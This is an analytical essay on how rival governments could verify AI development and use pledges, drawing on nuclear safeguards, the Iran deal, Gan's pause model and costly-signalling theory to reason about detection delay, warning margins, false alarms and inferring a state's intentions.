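The review of training runs is meant to catch a state that invents a method in secret and then wants to use it on a large scale. A small hidden cluster would be enough to invent the method, but the state would need a large data centre to train a frontier model. If inspectors already monitored all the large data centres, they could check the code for each run for undeclared methods. The check fails if the state also has a large hidden data centre, and Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge.

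A rival checking a unilateral pledge would have to rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, which Scher thinks would probably be the most effective ways to find secret projects in any case. He estimates that tens of thousands of researchers have relevant skills, which is not an impossible number to watch, and suggests offering informants money, as well as asylum for them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. But although the Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of people, its first major defection came more than 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

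Scher also guesses that making the research illegal would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. That seems plausible for companies and universities, which would fear prosecution and lose investors. A ban would not restrain a government that ordered the research itself.

Scher expects AI systems to take over much of AI research within several years. A secret project would then need chips but few people, so a rival would lose its best chance of hearing about it from someone inside.

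### Whether the best new systems still need large computing

These breaches would matter less if the most capable new systems still required enormous amounts of computing, because rivals could watch for computing on that scale. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides strong evidence that such systems did require it until recently. The study covered 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. At the frontier, training compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance. The compute used to train the top-scoring model grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, far more than any gain from better methods.

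However, their data end with GPT-4.5, and OpenAI used less compute to train its successor. Their compute estimates, which are based on the size of a model and its training data, also largely leave out reinforcement learning. Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP is consistent with this. The evidence from 2026 therefore gives little support to the idea that every leading model must come from a training run of record size.

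The evidence gives more support to the claim that a leading developer needs a lot of computing overall. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Some of that money pays for answering customers' questions, so the total does not show how much was spent on research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* predicts that halving the growth rate of compute would also halve the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. But the prediction assumes that AI systems will not speed up their own development without more chips, and a rival might fear that they will.

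Catching up takes much less compute than reaching a new frontier. Among the major developers that Mertens and colleagues studied, the compute needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years. When small developers are included, it fell about 8,000-fold. Some of the small developers may have trained their models on the outputs of larger models. That would not help anyone reach a new frontier, but a state trying to catch up could do the same.

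A rival that finds no large data centres in a country can therefore be fairly confident that the country is not leading in AI, unless the country rents computing abroad or has stolen a leading model. The country could still have a system as good as the leaders had two years earlier. If that older system could already help design a biological weapon, a limit on large training runs would no longer keep the country from having that ability.

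## When evidence of a breach comes early enough to matter

Discovering a breach helps a rival only if it still has time to do something about it. Let h be the time from the start of a breach until it causes serious harm or costs the rival its position. Let D be the detection delay, the time from the start of the breach until the rival learns of it, and let r be the response time, which the rival then needs to act effectively. The warning margin W is the time left over:

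W = h − (D + r)

If W is positive, the rival can act in time. If W is negative, it either discovers the breach too late or discovers it earlier but can't finish responding in time.

When a state breaks a use pledge in an instant, for example by letting a machine launch a missile, h is close to zero. W is then negative even if the rival detects the breach immediately, because it would still need time to respond. A long campaign of misuse gives warning only of its later stages.

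Suppose instead that a state has promised not to train models above a certain size, and that breaking the promise would give it a dangerous advantage after 12 months. If a rival finds out after 4 months and needs 3 months to respond, W is 12 − (4 + 3) = 5 months, which the rival can spend checking its evidence or negotiating. If it finds out after 10 months, W is 12 − (10 + 3) = −1 month, so its response would come a month too late even though it learned of the breach two months before the state gained the advantage.

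Responding to a breach a month sooner helps as much as detecting it a month sooner. A government can therefore make up for fairly slow intelligence by deciding beforehand what it will do, and may waste excellent intelligence if it hasn't decided.

The length of h depends partly on the wording of the pledge. Huawei took about 20 months from clearing land at Horinger to operating its first building there. If China had promised not to build such a site, those months would count towards h. If it had only promised not to train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, the breach would begin when a training run passed that total, and h would include only the time needed to finish the model and do harm with it.

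### Timely detection in nuclear safeguards

The idea that a warning must leave time for action is as old as nuclear arms control. In 1946 an American government study, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, called for danger signals that would "flash early enough to leave time adequate" for other nations to act. It concluded that inspection could not be the main safeguard while nations controlled their own nuclear industries, and proposed international ownership of the dangerous plants. A state that wanted a bomb would then have to seize a plant, which would be a clear warning to other states.

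Governments did not adopt that plan and came to rely instead on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's formal objective is the "timely detection" of any diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material, roughly the amount needed for one bomb. To decide what counts as timely, the agency estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a weapon. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports the detection goals for states where the agency has not ruled out undeclared nuclear activities, and the table compares these goals with the IAEA's estimates.

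| Material | Time to make weapon parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| Other unused forms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The middle column is a cautious estimate of h. It assumes the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, but leaves out the time to transport the material and assemble the bomb. The last column is the longest detection delay the agency aims to allow. For metal, inspectors could meet their goal and still learn of the diversion about three weeks after the parts were finished. In the other rows, the goal at best equals h, which leaves no time to respond.

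Cochran, who makes this criticism, considers the estimate for metal reasonable, since in 1945 Los Alamos apparently made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But he argues that even perfect detection within such a period would leave too little time for diplomacy, because the state would have its weapon before the agency's staff could finish a report to its governing board, let alone before the board could take the matter to the UN Security Council.

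The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal tried to make h longer, mainly by extending breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Breakout time was two to three months under an interim deal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*. The 2015 deal halved the number of centrifuges enriching uranium, to 5,060, and capped Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms. These limits raised breakout time to more than 12 months. Inspectors could visit the enrichment sites daily, and electronic seals on the stored centrifuges would alert them to tampering. If they had detected a breakout within a month, other governments would have had about 11 months to respond. The one-year figure guided the negotiations, but according to an earlier edition of a Congressional Research Service report, the deal did not explicitly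 require it.

The current edition, the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), says the estimate covered only plants Iran had declared. The US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. The deal allowed inspectors into a suspicious site within 24 days, but they had to find the site first. So the one-year breakout time was a good measure of how much warning there would be if Iran used known plants, but not if it used hidden ones. The time needed to complete a forbidden training run at Horinger would have the same limitation.

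The breakout time also did not last. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began exceeding its limits in 2019. By May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could produce enough uranium for a bomb in "probably less than one week", so even immediate detection would have left other governments only days to act before Iran had the uranium. Iran would still have needed to build the weapon, which an American general had said in 2023 would take several months.

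### What follows detection

Breakout time measures how long governments have to respond to a breach, not whether they will respond. The American strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought his contemporaries neglected this problem. In a 1961 article, he posed it as "after detection—what?" He had argued a year earlier, in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé 1960), that the risk of detection deters a state only if it also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains.

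*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) recounts Iklé's answer. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because memories are short. He thought economic and political sanctions would be hard to sustain, since the injured state might not want to endanger other policies over a breach that had already happened. He also doubted that sanctions would work without military measures, which he divided into restorative and punitive. Restorative measures return the injured state to the military position it would have held without the agreement. Punitive measures go further, for instance through a large increase in military spending that leaves the violator worse off than before.

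Iklé believed that restorative measures would deter weakly because the violator wins if nobody responds and is otherwise no worse off than with no agreement. He summarized this as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures deter better, but the injured state must pay for more weapons and accept a greater risk of an arms race.

The Soviet biological weapons programme supports much of his pessimism. By March 1980, American intelligence agencies strongly suspected that the programme existed, yet it continued for another 12 years. If a rival never responds effectively, its response time is in practice infinite, so evidence cannot give it a positive warning margin, however early it comes.

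For AI, the obvious restorative measure is for the violator's rival to resume whatever training it had given up. This might take weeks if its chips are still running and its researchers are still employed, but much longer if its laboratories have closed. A punitive measure might be to cut off the violator's supply of advanced chips, but this would need help from the few countries where firms make the chips and the machines that produce them. That help is far from certain. Roberts observes that states rarely join in enforcement when a breach does not threaten them, and notes that East Asian governments showed no interest in Iraqi violations.

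### How warning time shrinks during an AI pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) modelled how much time two rival countries would have to respond to a secret breach of an AI pause. His test is meant for agreements like Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race towards superintelligence. They pause in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause they declare their compute, open their research to each other and train models only in audited clusters, while inspectors count the chips.

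Gan's model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader's work, which Gan calls diffusion. Each month diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap between them. If the leader stops, the gap narrows and the follower has less left to learn, so it must cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. In the simplest version, where that research proceeds at a constant speed a, the follower catches up after

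catch-up time = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

Here G is the gap when the leader stops, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and ln is the natural logarithm. The AI Futures Project proposed that a follower four to eight months behind would need about 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. With a six-month lag, this requires diffusion to provide about 80 per cent of the follower's progress at first. Gan took the 12 months from that scenario, and his own contribution is to work out how that time changes.

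When both countries pause, neither improves its AI, and the gap between them stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research needs four times the compute to go twice as fast, so each country's research capacity doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating later in the pause begins with the same level of AI but more chips, so it catches up faster. It takes 12 months if it starts cheating at the beginning of the pause, 8.61 months if it starts after one year, and 5.74 months if it starts after two.

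The leader keeps its lead if it resumes development before the follower catches up. Unless the pause is due to end soon anyway, this requires

D + r < catch-up time

This is the same as requiring a positive warning margin, where h is the catch-up time. If detection and response together take 7 months, as in the earlier example, the margin is 5 months for a breach at the start of the pause, 1.61 months for one a year later, and −1.26 months for one after two years. It reaches zero soon after month 18, even though the leader's inspectors are as good as before and its lead looks the same.

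Iran's breakout time shrank similarly as it installed more centrifuges, but Iran had to exceed the deal's limits to install them. In Gan's model, both countries can add chips without breaking the agreement. If they also agreed to freeze their compute, and research capacity stopped growing, the catch-up time would no longer fall as the pause went on. It would also start out longer than 12 months, because that figure assumes the follower keeps adding chips while it catches up. Gan finds that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises the catch-up time to 13.3 months.

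The calculation applies to a leader that has stopped. If only the follower has made a pledge, the leader can carry on, and in Gan's simplified model it keeps its lead as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. A late discovery would then harm it much less. Early warning matters most to a state that has slowed its own programme because it trusted a rival's promise.

### Deterrence and the cost of monitoring

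Gan then asks when both countries would choose to keep the agreement. He gives each outcome a value, and the two countries value them identically:

- If both pause, each gets 2.5.
- If both race, each gets 1.0.
- If one secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6.

The values combine the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe, a share of control over powerful AI and the cost of development. With a mutual pause, for example, each country pays costs of 0.2 and has a 90 per cent chance of benefits worth 3, so the value is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5. A race raises the chance of catastrophe to 40 per cent and the cost to 0.8.

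If one country catches the other cheating in time, it resumes development and both end up in the race. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if caught. If p is the chance of being caught in time, cheating does not pay when

1.5 × p ≥ 0.7 × (1 − p)

This gives p ≥ 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

The less time the monitors have, the more monitoring the countries need to reach a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheater in time. Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of findings it would produce per month while a country was cheating. If w is the catch-up time minus the response time, in months, the chance of catching the cheater in time is 1 − e^(−m × w). This chance is at least 32 per cent when m is at least 0.383/w, which Gan calls the deterrence bound. His main example sets the response time to zero, so w equals the catch-up time.

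Each country must also prefer a monitored pause to a race. Gan assumes that monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Since a mutual pause is otherwise worth 1.5 more than a race, neither country will accept an m above the participation bound of 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings a month. The two bounds meet when w is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9 of the pause.

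| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Warning margin if D + r = 7 (months) | Cost of enough monitoring to deter (each country will pay up to 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 5.00 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 3.25 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.61 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.10 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | −1.26 | 1.80 |

The margin in the table and the countries' willingness to pay run out at almost the same time, but only because 7 months happens to be close to 6.89. The margin shows whether a leader with a known delay could respond in time. Gan's bounds show whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to discourage cheating, which is possible even if most breaches would succeed.

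At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating would take an average of 31 months to produce a finding, while the follower needs only 12 months to catch up. About 68 per cent of breaches would therefore succeed. In the model, a one-in-three chance of failure is still enough to deter cheating, because the cheater loses about twice as much from a failed breach as it gains from a successful one.

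This would do little to reassure a government that could not survive a successful breach. IAEA inspectors have usually aimed for at least a 90 per cent chance of detection. To match that at the start of the pause, Gan's countries would need about six times as much monitoring, which would cost each of them 5.2, more than three times the 1.5 that a pause is worth to them. Even if they spent the full 1.5 on monitoring, they would have only a 49 per cent chance of catching a breach in time.

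The response in Gan's model is what Iklé called restorative, since resuming the race puts both countries where they would have been without an agreement. Iklé doubted that such a response would deter cheating. It does in the model because both countries dislike racing so much. If a race were worth 2.0 to each country instead of 1.0, the monitors would need a 58 per cent chance of catching a cheater. The threat of resuming the race would not deter a government that feared the race less than its rival did.

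### The assumptions behind the numbers

Gan writes that no evidence guides two of the main values in his game, and he also chose the cost of monitoring, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. If monitoring cost half as much, the countries would keep cooperating until at least month 31.8, after which the 36-month pause in his example would end before a cheater could catch up. If it cost twice as much, they would never start cooperating. A response time of one month instead of zero would make the last date earlier, at month 14.8, and a response time of two months would make it month 10.9.

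The result also does not apply directly to Plan A, because in Gan's example the leader stops when AI can automate machine learning engineering, well before the level of top human experts at which Plan A would pause. His general finding is more useful than the date. On his assumptions, monitoring good enough at the start of a five-year pause would not be good enough at the end, so the countries would have to plan for it to improve or become cheaper.

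The example also assumes a weak follower, whose own research is equivalent to using 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. If detection and response took 7 months, the leader's margin would be −2.6 months from the first day. At Gan's baseline cost of monitoring, the two countries could not sustain any agreement.

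Gan also assumes that the leader would respond to a breach. He checked this using the risks from the AI Futures Project scenario behind his model, in which an immediate race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than restart the race, so its threat to do so is not believable, and monitoring cannot deter a breach. After 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, the risk of a race falls enough to make the threat believable, but the countries would stop cooperating after month 10.4. Iklé's worry therefore applies even to a government that is ready to act, because its only available response may be too dangerous.

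Perhaps the model's most doubtful assumption is that being overtaken is a decisive loss. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the start of a 36-month pause while the leader waits for the scheduled end. The follower overtakes the leader, but then has nobody ahead to learn from. The leader resumes and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. If only that milestone mattered, the follower's breach would not have been decisive.

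A temporary lead would be decisive if the follower could use it at once, for example to disable the leader's data centres. A rival must therefore decide what harm it fears before it can estimate h. The estimate may differ greatly between a cyberattack that a slightly better model makes possible and the loss of a long technological race.

Governments can also lengthen the catch-up time, h. Gan estimates that slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, which he likens to restricting its access to hardware, would raise h at the start of the pause from 12 to 13.5 months. He estimates that using better security for algorithms to halve diffusion would raise it to 14.9 months. In the example with D + r = 7, better security would add nearly three months to the leader's margin, even if its intelligence gathering did not improve.

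### False alarms

In Gan's main model, every finding is true and both countries accept it, but real monitors make mistakes. According to Cochran, the IAEA's advisers listed the probability of a false alarm as one of four quantities the agency needed to specify. Inspectors regularly find that a plant's measured stock of nuclear material differs from its records, and the cause may be theft or imprecise measurement. Similarly, a burst of activity at a data centre may come from a forbidden training run or a popular new commercial service.

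When breaches are rare, even fairly accurate monitoring produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a state breaks its pledge in one year out of twenty, and monitors catch 80 per cent of breaches but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. The chance of a true alarm in any year is 0.05 × 0.8 = 4 per cent, and the chance of a false one is 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5 per cent, so about seven alarms in ten would be false. A government would be wise to seek more evidence before acting, but gathering it would delay the response by weeks or months.

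False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a country that keeps its word may be punished anyway. In Gan's game, a 10 per cent chance that a false alarm restarts the race would lower the value of keeping the agreement from 2.5 to 2.35. All else equal, the monitors would then need a 39 per cent chance of catching a cheater, and the critical window would rise from 6.89 to about 9.8 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that window in the first year of the pause.

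A true finding may not persuade others. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. When the Clinton administration bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, critics did not accept that the plant had been making weapons. Roberts adds that governments may dispute evidence because arguing is easier than imposing penalties. A rival that needs its allies' help must allow time to persuade them, so it may need strong evidence months earlier than a rival that can act alone.

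### Whether early evidence invites an attack

Early evidence could also make a crisis worse. A rival that sees another state building a forbidden data centre may bomb it before training ends, and a large, immobile building would be easy to hit. Cold War strategists had a similar fear about poorly protected missiles and bombers. Pool (1961), in *On Escalation and Deterrence*, described a common view that such weapons, if suited to a first strike, tempt the other side to attack them before their owner can use them.

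Exposure may also make the violator hurry. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that a state hiding a nuclear programme may pause it, roll it back or rush to build a bomb if others become much better at detecting it. Rushing would shorten h just as the rival began to respond. In the example with a 5-month margin, a violator that finished in 7 months instead of 12 would eliminate the margin.

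Iran illustrates this danger. The United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025, after the IAEA had declared Iran in violation of its obligations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities?* American intelligence agencies had publicly assessed that year that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. But Iran had a large stock of enriched uranium and a breakout time of perhaps a few days, so a government that waited for proof that Iran had decided to build a bomb might have received it very late.

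The attack also made Iran's nuclear programme harder to monitor. The Congressional Research Service reports that the IAEA withdrew its inspectors after the strikes and that the state of the programme is now unclear. The IAEA believes that Iran's enriched uranium is still in the country, including 440.9 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride enriched to as much as 60 per cent. Iran may now need more time to build a bomb, but others would probably also take longer to notice if it tried.

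The pressure to attack comes mainly from having too little time, and earlier evidence gives a government more time. With five months' warning, it can demand an explanation, ask for an inspection and prepare to resume its own programme. If it has only a few days, it may have to choose between attacking and accepting the result. The United States found the Krasnoyarsk radar while the Soviet Union was still building it, and spent years pursuing the matter through diplomacy, though the Soviet nuclear arsenal was also a strong reason not to bomb the radar. Hiding programmes from rivals would not reliably prevent attacks, because a government that cannot see what another state is building may assume the worst.

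A state can also arrange its forces so that it depends less on warning. Missiles in submarines or hardened silos can survive an attack, so their owner does not have to launch them within minutes of an uncertain alarm, according to a passage on nuclear strategy reproduced by the blog Isegoria. A government worried about a rival's secret AI programme could similarly strengthen its computer networks and keep its own researchers and chips ready. It would then lose less by waiting a few weeks to find out whether an alarm was true.

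## What a pledge reveals about intentions

A government's existing opinion of another state will influence how it judges an uncertain alarm. A pledge can change that opinion. Rivals can therefore learn from a pledge both whether the state is keeping its word and what sort of state made the pledge.

Whether a state keeps a pledge may not reveal its intentions. A state with no hostile plans may break a promise about military AI because its officers have stopped checking the machine's recommendations, while a state that intends to attack may keep every promise until it is ready. Political scientists call the hidden preferences behind such conduct a state's "type". Below, a restrained state is one that would not use a large lead in AI to conquer or coerce others, and an aggressive state is one that would. Real governments are usually more mixed than these two types.

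In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that essentially two problems can lead rational states to fight when a bargain would leave both better off. The first is that states know things about their own strength and resolve that others don't, and have reasons to misrepresent them. The second is that states may be unable to commit to keeping the bargain. Better evidence about a state's intentions helps with the first problem but much less with the second, because a state that sincerely means to keep a promise today may have strong reasons to break it in five years.

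### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that a state can make without giving anything up. Rivals learn little from it, since a state with the opposite intentions could say the same thing. For the United States, the 2024 statement with China about human control of nuclear weapons was close to cheap talk, because Washington had already made a broader commitment. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, also count private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, but they think a rival can learn something when officials stress the same goals over a long period.

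A costly signal is more convincing because a state with different intentions would be unwilling to send it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to send one. They can tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, for example by making a promise so public that voters would punish them for breaking it. Or they can sink costs by spending resources immediately, for example to mobilise troops. In his model leaders never bluff with either method, though he noted that real leaders do not always follow this logic.

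Many acts combine the two. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) pointed out that a state pays for mobilisation whatever happens next, but also improves its chance of winning if war comes. When he put both effects into one model, bluffing became possible.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two kinds of cost by asking when the state incurs the cost and whether it depends on what the state does later. The table gives an AI example of each kind. The one for reducible costs comes from Patell and Guest, and the others come from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

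| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Does the cost depend on its later conduct? | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk | Now | No | Building large test facilities |
| Installment | Later, once or repeatedly | No | Running an accounting system for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, it can recover the cost by keeping its word | Keeping chips in a foreign country that would seize them after a breach |

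Quek illustrates installment costs with an American nuclear base abroad. The United States pays up front to build the base, then pays to guard and maintain it for as long as it remains. He estimates the upkeep of a base with 20 warheads at about $260 million a year. A rival may discount installment costs, partly because they lie in the future and partly because the state might stop paying them.

His examples of reducible costs are about threats. A government that builds bomb shelters makes a war less costly for itself, so its threat to fight becomes more believable. Patell and Guest apply the idea to promises of peace, where a state recovers its costs by staying peaceful. It could keep using its chips in another country remotely, but would lose them if it attacked. This penalty would not depend on voters caring about a broken promise to foreigners. But a state strong enough to overwhelm its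 rivals might be able to take the chips back, unless the host destroyed them first.

Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They read that one country had threatened war over territory, and that its threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They rated, from 0 to 6, how likely the country was to carry out the threat.

| Kind of cost | Average rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
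|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Of the four kinds of cost, only reducible costs, which the country could recover, made the threat more believable when they were small. Quek suggests that a small signal may reveal that a state is unwilling to bear the cost of a bigger one. Comparisons between the kinds are uncertain, though, because people must have been reacting partly to the wording. A cost of zero is the same whatever its kind, yet the ratings at zero ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. At the highest cost, reducible costs and tied hands made the threat almost equally believable. The experiment also concerned threats, and people may judge promises of restraint differently.

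A development pledge doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The main sacrifice is the AI that the state gives up, and a state that secretly cheats avoids most of that sacrifice. If rivals cannot monitor the pledge, it is therefore close to cheap talk, however much an honest state gives up. A state usually gives up less under a use pledge, because it can go on building AI and using it for anything the pledge doesn't cover.

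### What a rival should infer

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a rival should learn from a pledge:

odds that the state is restrained, after the pledge = odds before it × (chance that a restrained state would make it ÷ chance that an aggressive state would make it)

Suppose a rival has no idea whether a state is restrained or aggressive, so it puts the chance that the state is restrained at 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1. It thinks 90 per cent of restrained states and 80 per cent of aggressive ones would make a certain use pledge. If the state makes the pledge, the odds rise to 0.9/0.8, or 1.125 to 1, so the rival should now put the chance at 53 per cent.

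An aggressive state has more reason to avoid a development pledge. If it keeps the pledge, it gives up power that it wants, and if it breaks the pledge, it may have to build things that other states can see. Suppose 60 per cent of restrained states would make the pledge but only 20 per cent of aggressive ones would. If a state was equally likely to be either kind beforehand, making the pledge raises the chance that it is restrained to 75 per cent.

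The rival can learn more by watching what happens after the pledge. If every aggressive state that makes the development pledge breaks it within a year, and rivals catch 30 per cent of them with no false alarms, all the restrained states and 70 per cent of the aggressive ones will get through the year without a detected breach. The odds that a state with no detected breach is restrained therefore rise from 3:1 to 3:0.7, or about 4.3:1.

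| What the rival learns | Chance of this if the state is restrained | Chance if it is aggressive | Chance that the state is restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 50% |
| It makes the use pledge | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| It makes the development pledge instead | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| A year then passes with no detected breach | 100% | 70% | 81% |

These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If only half of the aggressive states tried to cheat in the first year, the last figure would be 78 per cent.

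The rival learns much less from a quiet year under a use pledge. An aggressive state may have no reason to break the pledge until a war starts or its AI is good enough to win one. If it is waiting, it behaves exactly as a restrained state would, so after ten quiet years the rival should still put the chance that the state is restrained at 53 per cent. Even if aggressive states broke the pledge at once and rivals caught 5 per cent of them, that figure would rise only to 54 per cent.

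An aggressive state can also wait under a development pledge, and other states then learn no more about its intentions from its restraint than they would under a use pledge. But a state that keeps a development pledge doesn't build the banned systems while it waits, whereas a use pledge would let it spend the same years building them openly.

A state's refusal to make a pledge is informative too. In this example, 10 per cent of restrained states and 20 per cent of aggressive ones would refuse the use pledge. For the development pledge, the figures are 40 and 80 per cent. Either refusal should lower the rival's estimate of the probability that the state is restrained to 33 per cent. Refusing the use pledge would be much rarer, but both refusals are equally strong evidence of aggression because an aggressive state is twice as likely as a restrained one to refuse either pledge.

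### Why an aggressive state may pay to look restrained

The 20 per cent is the most doubtful figure in the example, because an aggressive state may badly want to look harmless. Patell and Guest study how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This would be a use pledge by a country that might hold what Patell and Guest call a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way by every means of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They think it is far from clear that AI could give any country such an advantage. But a rival that feared such an advantage might attack first, and both types of state would want to prevent that attack.

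In their model, a preventive war costs each side c. An aggressive state gains V from dominating its rival, and a restrained state gains nothing. Suppose a state could avoid the war by paying a sunk cost m. It would pay if

restrained state: m ≤ c

aggressive state: m ≤ V + c

If war means a loss of 10 and domination a gain of 50, the restrained state will accept a loss of up to 10 to avoid war, and the aggressive state up to 60. No required loss can distinguish them, because a restrained state would refuse any loss large enough to deter an aggressive one. Patell and Guest reach the same result for installment costs, which the state also bears whatever it does later.

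Tied hands can work better in the model. If the penalty for breaking the promise is greater than V, an aggressive state will make the promise and then keep it, so the rival is safe even though it still doesn't know which type of state it faces. The rival could learn the type in a special case, where an aggressive state would rather fight at once than gain an advantage and leave it unused. Such a state would refuse a promise that carried a large enough penalty.

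In practice, it is difficult to make the penalty that large because of what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. The penalty has to deter the state after AI has made it far stronger. A fine that seems enormous now could be trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed. Foreign governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate later, but a dominant state may no longer need their cooperation. Its voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary if the country seems to benefit. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since a state might prefer to be an admired leader than a hated one, but that it would probably not be enough to deter the state.

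They also describe a type-shift problem, which is that a state's type can change. A restrained president may lose an election, or may become more ambitious as domination comes within reach. If the rival would lose L by being dominated, and p is the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive before it gains the advantage, the rival will refrain from attacking only if

p ≤ c/L

If the rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from being dominated, it can tolerate a 10 per cent chance of domination. A state with a 3 per cent chance of turning aggressive each year would pass that level in the fourth year, even if everyone agreed that its present leaders were sincere. Patell and Guest suggest that continuing diplomacy can help by giving rivals fresh evidence, though talks with today's leaders cannot settle what their successors will want. The problem is worse for use pledges, because new leaders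 inherit whatever AI the old ones built. If the old leaders had kept a development pledge, the new ones would first have to build the AI.

If Patell and Guest are right about upfront costs, the Bayesian example needs different numbers. Suppose aggressive states are as willing as restrained ones to make the development pledge, and 60 per cent of each make it. The rival then learns nothing from the pledge, and its estimate of the chance that the state is restrained stays at 50 per cent instead of rising to 75. If 80 per cent of aggressive states made the pledge, the estimate would fall to 43 per cent.

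The rival could still learn from monitoring. If aggressive and non-aggressive states are equally likely to make the pledge, a year without a detected breach would raise the rival's estimate that the state is not aggressive from 50 to 59 per cent if it catches 30 per cent of cheaters, and to 77 per cent if it catches 70 per cent. A well-monitored development pledge could therefore inform the rival within a year even if the announcement revealed nothing. The same figures would apply to a use pledge if aggressive states broke it at once and were caught as often, but an aggressive state that expects decisive power has strong reason to wait before breaking it.

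Patell and Guest leave out of their study the option of not building decisive AI at all, and their argument about mimicry applies only partly to a development pledge that rules it out. An aggressive state can accept almost any sacrifice to join a use pledge because it expects to gain more from decisive AI later. If it keeps a development pledge, it gives up that gain. It can still promise and cheat, so its promise alone reveals little about its intentions, but evidence that it has kept the promise reveals more.

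Uncertainty about whether AI will give a state decisive power also makes reassurance easier. In the original example, a rival that is 81 per cent confident the state is not aggressive still sees a 19 per cent chance that it is. If AI were sure to give the state decisive power, that risk would be well above the 10 per cent the rival can tolerate. If there is only a one-in-five chance that the state will gain such power, the risk falls to about 4 per cent, and attacking makes no sense. Patell and Guest consider such doubts realistic. They add that a rival expecting to catch up needs reassurance only until it does.

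### Giving up what a state could not build

A state may also promise not to build something because it can't. Dmitry Stefanovich, writing in Bidgood and Revill's study, acknowledges this objection to Russia's moratorium on deploying intermediate-range missiles. Russia deployed no meaningful number of them between 2019 and mid-2025, but critics can argue that it lacked the technology and factories to do so.

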